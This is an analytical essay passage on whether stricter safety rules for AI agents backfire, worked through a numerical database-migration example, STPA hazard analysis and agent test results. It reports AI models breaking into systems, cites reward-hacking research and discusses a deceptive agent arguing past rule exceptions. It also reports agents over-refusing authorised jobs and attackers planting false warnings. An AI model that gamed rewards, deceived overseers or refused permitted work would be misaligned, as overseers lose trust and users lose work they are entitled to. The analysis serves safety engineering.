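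Campos also points out that recent incidents cluster around cybersecurity. But in cybersecurity tests, developers give models hacking tools and ask them to break into systems, so more incidents would be likely there anyway. The best-known example fits the hypothesis poorly, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and left out its product filters before the models broke into Hugging Face. Some trained caution may have remained, but strict safeguards are not an obvious cause.

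The reward-hacking results make the idea somewhat more plausible, because they suggest that the way training presents a forbidden act can affect behaviour elsewhere. They concern models that training rewarded for the forbidden act, however, while misuse safeguards reward models for refusing it. The hypothesis is therefore still a conjecture, and Campos proposes three tests:

- Researchers would write prompts that range from close to cybersecurity to clearly unrelated, and measure misaligned behaviour at each distance. Campos predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject.
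- OpenAI and Anthropic would each estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used its models, and double it to cover the other company. If the total is above 50%, Campos would remove the cyber safeguards trained into the models.
- Developers would compare models with weaker and stronger trained safeguards, each under content filters that range from none to very strict. Campos suspects that filters alone could cause the problem, because they can shut an agent down mid-task.

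Outside researchers could run the first test now, but a steep rise alone wouldn't show that the safeguards caused it, because prompts about hacking also give a model more opportunities to misbehave. The researchers would need to run the same prompts on a model without the safeguards.

The second test measures whether the safeguards still stop attackers, not misalignment, and it could give the wrong answer. Suppose safeguards stop 90 of every 100 attacks, and the ten that succeed all use the two companies' models. The share of successful attacks that use those models is then 100%, so companies following the test would remove safeguards that prevent nine attacks in ten. To avoid this mistake, they would also have to estimate how many attackers gave up.

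The third test is the most informative because it varies the safeguards. If the hypothesis is right, stronger safeguards should lead to more misbehaviour near forbidden subjects, even when the model, tools and tasks are otherwise the same. Campos already favours removing most cyber safeguards and the trained biological ones, while keeping the filters for biological risks. But Campos also writes in the post that such a decision needs experimental evidence, and that the best policy is probably not at either extreme.

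## How to tell in advance whether a stricter rule will backfire

Before adopting a stricter rule, a team can estimate whether it will backfire. It can start with the cases that the new rule would block and the old one allows, and compare the expected harm from acting in those cases with the expected harm from the fallback. This comparison extends the harm derivative for a confidence threshold to any rule. It requires only a list of cases and a rough estimate of the harm from each outcome.

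Suppose a software company is moving its clients' databases to a new system. An agent does each migration overnight, in 12 steps. In steps 1 to 4, it backs up and copies the data while the client keeps using the old database. In steps 5 to 10, it takes the client offline and switches the client's services to the new database one at a time. In steps 11 and 12, with the client back online, it deletes the old database and its backups. The agent currently stops on errors but continues through warnings. After a bad night, someone proposes that it halt on any warning and wait for an engineer to arrive in the morning.

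The figures are invented. Of 1,200 past migrations, 120 raised a warning, ten at each step, and one warning in ten signalled a real fault. One unit of harm is ten minutes of downtime for one client. Carrying on past a real fault damages records, which causes 100 units of harm. In the last two steps it causes 1,000, because the agent then deletes the only good copy. Halting postpones the work by a night, which causes 1 unit. In steps 5 to 10 it also leaves the client offline for ten hours, which brings the total to about 60 units.

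| Rule | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–10 | Steps 11–12 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on through warnings | 400 | 600 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Halt on any warning | 40 | 3,600 | 20 | 3,660 |
| Halt on any warning except in steps 5–10 | 40 | 600 | 20 | 660 |
| Halt on any warning, with rollback in steps 5–10 | 40 | 360 | 20 | 420 |

The proposed rule would backfire, raising total harm from 3,000 units to 3,660. But in half of the steps, halting is far better than carrying on, and a rule that halts only in those steps would cut the total to 660. An average over all 120 warnings would not have shown this difference between steps.

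### Changing what happens after the halt

The last row of the table has the proposed rule with a different fallback. If a warning comes while the client is offline, the agent switches the client back to the old database. This takes 20 minutes and postpones the migration by a night, which causes 3 units of harm. One rollback in 20 fails and leaves the client offline until morning, which adds another 60. The expected harm is 3 + 0.05 × 60 = 6 units per warning, compared with 10 for carrying on. Adding the rollback changes halting on any warning from the worst of the rules to the best.

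A safe checkpoint can have the same effect. Suppose the company reorganises steps 5 to 10 so that the client can run normally at the end of each one. After a warning, the agent finishes its current step and then halts. If running on a mixture of the two databases overnight causes 2 units of harm, and the risk of finishing the step on bad data adds another 2, these steps cause 240 units of harm instead of 360.

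If the rollback fails more than about 12% of the time when the agent needs it, carrying on is better again. The company could rehearse the rollback, and 25 successes in a row would be reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 12%, because a rollback that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. But the rehearsals have to include real faults, because a fault such as a full disk could both trigger the warning and make the rollback fail.

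### Effects on everyone else

A rule can also affect cases that it doesn't block. Let B be the set of newly blocked cases, aᵢ the expected harm from acting in case i, and mᵢ the expected harm from the fallback, including any delay to that case. The change in total harm is then

ΔH = Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ) + T + Q + L + S + I,

where the sum runs over B and the other terms cover indirect effects:

- T is the harm from extra time in cases that pass. In the migration, the rollback saves 240 units compared with the rule that exempts steps 5 to 10. Spread over 1,200 migrations, that is only two minutes of downtime each. If preparing for a rollback keeps every client offline for longer than that, the exemption is better.
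- Q is the harm from extra load on reviewers. It includes longer waits and less careful answers for the cases they were already handling.
- L is the harm from lost learning. The company knows that nine warnings in ten are harmless only because the agent used to carry on. Once it halts every time, engineers will have to investigate the halted migrations, or finish some of them on a copy, to keep that figure up to date.
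- S is the harm from people switching to other tools. If staff moved a tenth of the migrations to a script that ignores warnings, total harm under the rollback rule would rise from 420 units to 678.
- I is the harm from changes in what the agent tries to do. An agent trained to finish migrations might learn to run commands with warnings turned off. The number of warnings would fall, which would look like an improvement, so the company should count them in the database's own log.

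Any of these terms can also be negative. Engineers who find halted migrations every morning may finally fix whatever causes the false warnings.

A stricter rule can't raise expected total harm if the fallback does no more expected harm in total than acting would across the newly blocked cases, and the rule's indirect effects add no net harm. The fallback always meets the first condition if it causes no harm for as long as it lasts, counting any harm from leaving the task undone.

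If the advantage of acting over using the fallback grows with confidence, as it usually does, a team raising a confidence threshold needs to check only the most confident case that the new threshold would block. If the fallback is better in that case, it is also better in all the less confident ones.

When the figures are uncertain, the team can compare the lowest plausible harm from acting with the highest plausible harm from the fallback. In steps 11 and 12 of the migration, carrying on would cause 10 units of harm per warning even if only one warning in 100 were real. Halting there would be worse only if it did more than ten times as much harm as the company expects. In steps 5 to 10 without a rollback, halting is better only if more than 60% of warnings are real. The company's estimate is 10%, and the rule would still do more harm than carrying on under any reasonable revision of that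 figure.

### Looking for harms nobody has listed

These sums include only the harms somebody has thought of. To find the others, safety engineers use *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe in the *STPA Handbook*. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what can give which commands and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it could be unsafe in one of four ways:

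- The controller doesn't give it.
- The controller gives it when it shouldn't, or gives it wrongly.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

Finally, they work out how each of these could come about, for instance through a flawed procedure or missing feedback.

Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. Braking during a normal takeoff is unsafe, and so is failing to brake after landing. Braking can also start too late after touchdown, or stop before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Each of these cases becomes a constraint, so the brakes must not engage during a normal takeoff and must engage after landing. A team that starts from an accident tends to write only rules that forbid an action, but the method also requires it to look for rules that demand one.

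The company could treat "halt" as a command in the same way:

| How the halt could be unsafe | In the migration |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent deletes the old database although the copy is incomplete |
| Given when it shouldn't be | A harmless warning stops the agent while the client is offline |
| Too early or too late | The agent halts just before it saves a checkpoint, or just after it deletes the backups |
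| Too short or too long | The agent resumes before anyone fixes the fault, or stays halted after an engineer has fixed it |

STPA doesn't weigh these entries against each other. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method, and they keep an unsafe action on the list even if it is unlikely or another safeguard would probably catch it. STPA can therefore show that the proposed rule could cause harm, but only the comparison of harms can show whether that harm outweighs the harm the rule would prevent.

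The rollback needs the same scrutiny. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop by MIT and Google, analysed the command to return an online service to its previous version. The old version may not work with the current database layout. An engineer may stop the rollback too soon, leaving part of the service on the faulty version. The system may also refuse the command because a freeze blocks all changes, another engineer has to approve it, or it would overwrite a protected emergency repair.

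The migration company could easily cause a freeze by accident. If "halt on any warning" means the agent may change nothing afterwards, the rule also blocks the rollback, and total harm goes back to 3,660 units. The rule has to stop the migration but still allow the steps that make stopping safe. The company also has to decide what happens to orders that clients place in the new database before a rollback, since the old one won't contain them.

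The workshop also indicates how much effort this takes. Google engineers found seven critical flaws in 26 hours of work on a design the company had already approved for release. They say this prevented a region-wide outage.

An earlier Google outage shows what such an analysis can catch. Google engineers describe it in an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. In 2021, a program that adjusts how much computing capacity each service may use received wrong data and calculated a limit far below what an important service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a major outage. A longer delay would have made no difference, because nobody knew there was a change to review.

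### What STPA has found in AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to AI agents, mostly in theory. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. In its example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the reason in its email to colleagues.

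Under the analysis, the agent must keep private details out of its emails and promptly tell everyone attending when a meeting moves. An obvious rule, banning the agent from sending email once it has read the calendar, would meet the first requirement but break the second, leaving people waiting for a meeting that has moved. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose listing the actions the agent must take as well as those it must not. They would have the user confirm only ambiguous or high-stakes decisions, rather than approve every step.

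Researchers used a formal model to check rules meant to stop a small agent with three tools from leaking private data. The model searches every sequence of actions up to a certain length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. This result is promising, but it doesn't show how a real agent would behave or whether the labels marking data as private would be accurate.

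In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents from several developers to study a coding agent inside an AI company. They list several failures to act as unsafe, including not writing code for a valid task and not running commands the task requires. They also list shutting down an agent that is working normally, or before it is clear that the agent has stopped responding. An analysis limited to harmful actions would have missed all of these.

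However, they left the column for actions that stop too soon or continue too long empty for all seven commands. Leveson and Thomas say this category applies only to actions that last for some time, but a shell command can run for hours, and killing it halfway can leave files or databases in a bad state. None of their eight hazards describes necessary work going undone, either, and they connect the coding agent's failures to act with hazards such as poorly matched safeguards, which is a rather loose fit. A team that wants to use STPA to find the harm of a stricter rule should put that harm on the list of losses at the start.

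One of their constraints would help the migration company directly. It requires that a system never become so dependent on the agent, or on another component, that nobody can safely roll it back or shut it down. Without a rollback, steps 5 to 10 break that constraint every night.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI, and tried them on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses. The hazards it identified included unlogged model calls, governing rules that changed between runs, and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

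None of these studies compares accidents before and after the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably produce different lists. STPA is a good way to find questions to test, but the team still has to test them.

### Tests before release

The easiest test is to apply the new rule to old records. This identifies the 120 migrations the rule would have halted, and the company already knows what happened when the agent carried on with them. The records don't show what would have happened after a halt, because the agent never halted on a warning. To find that out, engineers have to stop some migrations on a copy of the system and measure how long recovery takes.

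They should also test the agent on matched pairs of cases, in which the same warning is harmless in one version and comes from a real fault in the other. Paired accuracy measures whether the agent can tell them apart, but it treats a wrong halt in step 3 the same as one in step 7, which does 60 times as much harm here. The company also has to weight each mistake by its harm and frequency.

A rule that works for one model can fail for another, as in *AgentAbstain*. Under the safety policy that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed one of 24 authorised jobs instead of six, while GPT-5.4-mini completed 19 instead of 17 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 15 instead of 11. All three also blocked more of the hazardous jobs. With so few authorised jobs, the small gains could be chance, but the company should still repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

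After a safeguard blocks an action, the agent often fails to finish its task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. A checker examined each proposed action and sent it back with an explanation if it broke the rules. The checker intercepted up to 94% of the forbidden actions, but after a block the agents completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. The checks also made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Larger models may recover better from a block.

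Sah and colleagues separate tasks completed safely, tasks completed by breaking a rule, and failures. This is a sensible minimum for any test, because a single success rate wouldn't distinguish an agent that behaves well from one that takes forbidden shortcuts. If the checker and the agent still disagreed after three attempts, their system let the last action through. A team that didn't know about such a setting could easily think its rule was stricter than it was.

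The results need to be compared across groups and at several levels of strictness. A shop that closes at night may hardly notice ten hours offline, while a hospital could lose access to patient records. The company might compare what happens when the agent halts on no warnings, only serious ones, or all of them, with separate results for clients that work at night. If a stricter setting improves the average but increases harm to hospitals, that is a reason to give hospitals a different fallback.

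The next step is a load test in which many cases fail for the same reason, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Suppose a network fault halts 50 migrations at once, and the one engineer available in the morning needs 20 minutes for each. The average client waits another 8.5 hours, which adds 51 units of harm to the 60 from the night. An automatic rollback would avoid most of the queue, but only if the system can handle 50 rollbacks at the same time.

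### A staged release with a way to stop

After these tests, the company can introduce the rule for 1% of migrations, then 10%, then all of them. Google's engineers release new versions of their software in these stages. If the company assigns migrations to the old and new rules at random, it can also compare the two directly. It should decide in advance what would make it stop the rollout, including harm from halted migrations.

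Penn Medicine describes a similar trial in hospitals. It tested a computer alert that made it very hard for clinicians to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians dropped the second drug after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under the usual practice. The review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received a drug when they needed it, though none came to harm.

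The trial doesn't show that the strict alert raised total harm. The strict group had 194 alerts, so the alert prevented roughly 85 more of the risky prescriptions than usual practice would have. It would have backfired only if each delay was more than about 21 times as harmful as an average prescription it prevented. That is possible, since most patients who take both drugs don't bleed and a delayed blood thinner can be fatal. The trial is still a good model because the researchers compared a strict rule with a looser one, someone was looking for harm from inaction, and the board could stop the trial.

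Such harm seems to be uncommon, at least with medical alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those that measured patient outcomes found a benefit. The exceptions it mentions are the four delays and a study in which surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of antibiotics. A team should not assume that its rule will backfire, though many of the studies measured only prescribing and couldn't have detected harm to patients.

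Once the rule is in force, incident reports must record what it stopped. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose logging the time, the blocked tool, the missing condition, the user's message, the attempted recovery and its result. For the migration, the company should also record what state the halt left the client in, how long that state lasted and who else it affected. It should follow up on a random sample of halts too, because a client who lost a night's orders may never connect the loss with the rule.

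### The case for strict rules

The comparison so far covers only harms the company can estimate, but a strict rule may also guard against harms too rare for any test to reveal, as with Anthropic's original biology filter. In the migration example, halting on any warning without a rollback adds 660 units of harm over 1,200 migrations, or 0.55 per migration. If halting also prevented disasters that would each do a million units of harm, the strict rule would be worthwhile as long as it prevented more than one per 1.8 million migrations. The company's records can't rule that out, because even with no disasters in 1,200 migrations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 400.

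Irreversible harm is also different because it removes the chance to correct a mistake. If the agent halts before deleting the old database, every option stays open, which is well worth one night's delay. Writers at Google similarly argue in a USENIX publication that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, must be prevented absolutely.

This argument still holds when a stricter rule is known to backfire, provided that the measured harm left out a rare disaster and the fallback can't cause one itself. It fails if the fallback is just as dangerous. A hospital that loses its records for ten hours could also suffer irreversible harm, so the company would have to count possible disasters both with and without the stricter rule.

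Attackers are another good reason for strictness. Tests on ordinary cases measure how often a rule fails by chance, but an attacker can keep trying until it fails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. Doshi and colleagues therefore prefer fixed rules to models that judge each action, even if the agent becomes less useful. An exception for "harmless" warnings would be particularly risky if the agent decided what was harmless by reading text that an attacker could have written.

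A known reversal doesn't weaken this argument much, but it changes how the rule should be written. Under "halt on any warning", anyone who can trigger a warning at the right moment can take a client offline for ten hours, much as Xiao's false warnings stopped agents from doing legitimate work. Neither the halt nor the exception should depend on text from outsiders. The company could base both on the step number and on whether a test restore of the backup has succeeded, because an attacker would find these much harder to fake.

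Strict rules also make sense when nobody can verify the agent's judgement. An agent that estimates the harm of its own actions can be wrong without knowing it, and a deceptive one could argue its way past any rule that allows exceptions for good reasons. The agent's claim that a halt would do more harm is therefore weak evidence. But the migration company doesn't rely on that claim. Its engineers found the problem in their own records and can write the exception in advance, so the agent still has nothing to decide. Unverifiable judgement is a reason not to let the agent make exceptions, but it doesn't justify keeping a rule that people have found to be harmful.

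Finally, a simple rule is easy to audit. Anyone can search a log for a warning and check that the agent halted, but people can dispute whether it followed a rule that depends on expected harm. Exceptions also tend to accumulate. Carlucci and colleagues describe how reasonable adjustments, each made to save time or reduce false alarms, could gradually weaken all of a company's safeguards at the same time. They suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions and each reviewer's workload.

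Ease of auditing can justify a somewhat worse rule, because a better rule that nobody can check may not stay better for long. It can't justify a large known harm, especially when a slightly longer rule would be almost as easy to check. "Halt on any warning, and if the client is offline, switch it back first" adds one condition, which an auditor can verify from the same log. It also keeps the strict trigger, so the company gives up very little of the original proposal's appeal. If rollback is impossible, the next best choice is to exempt steps 5 to 10, name a person responsible for the exemption, and set a date when it expires unless the company tests it again.
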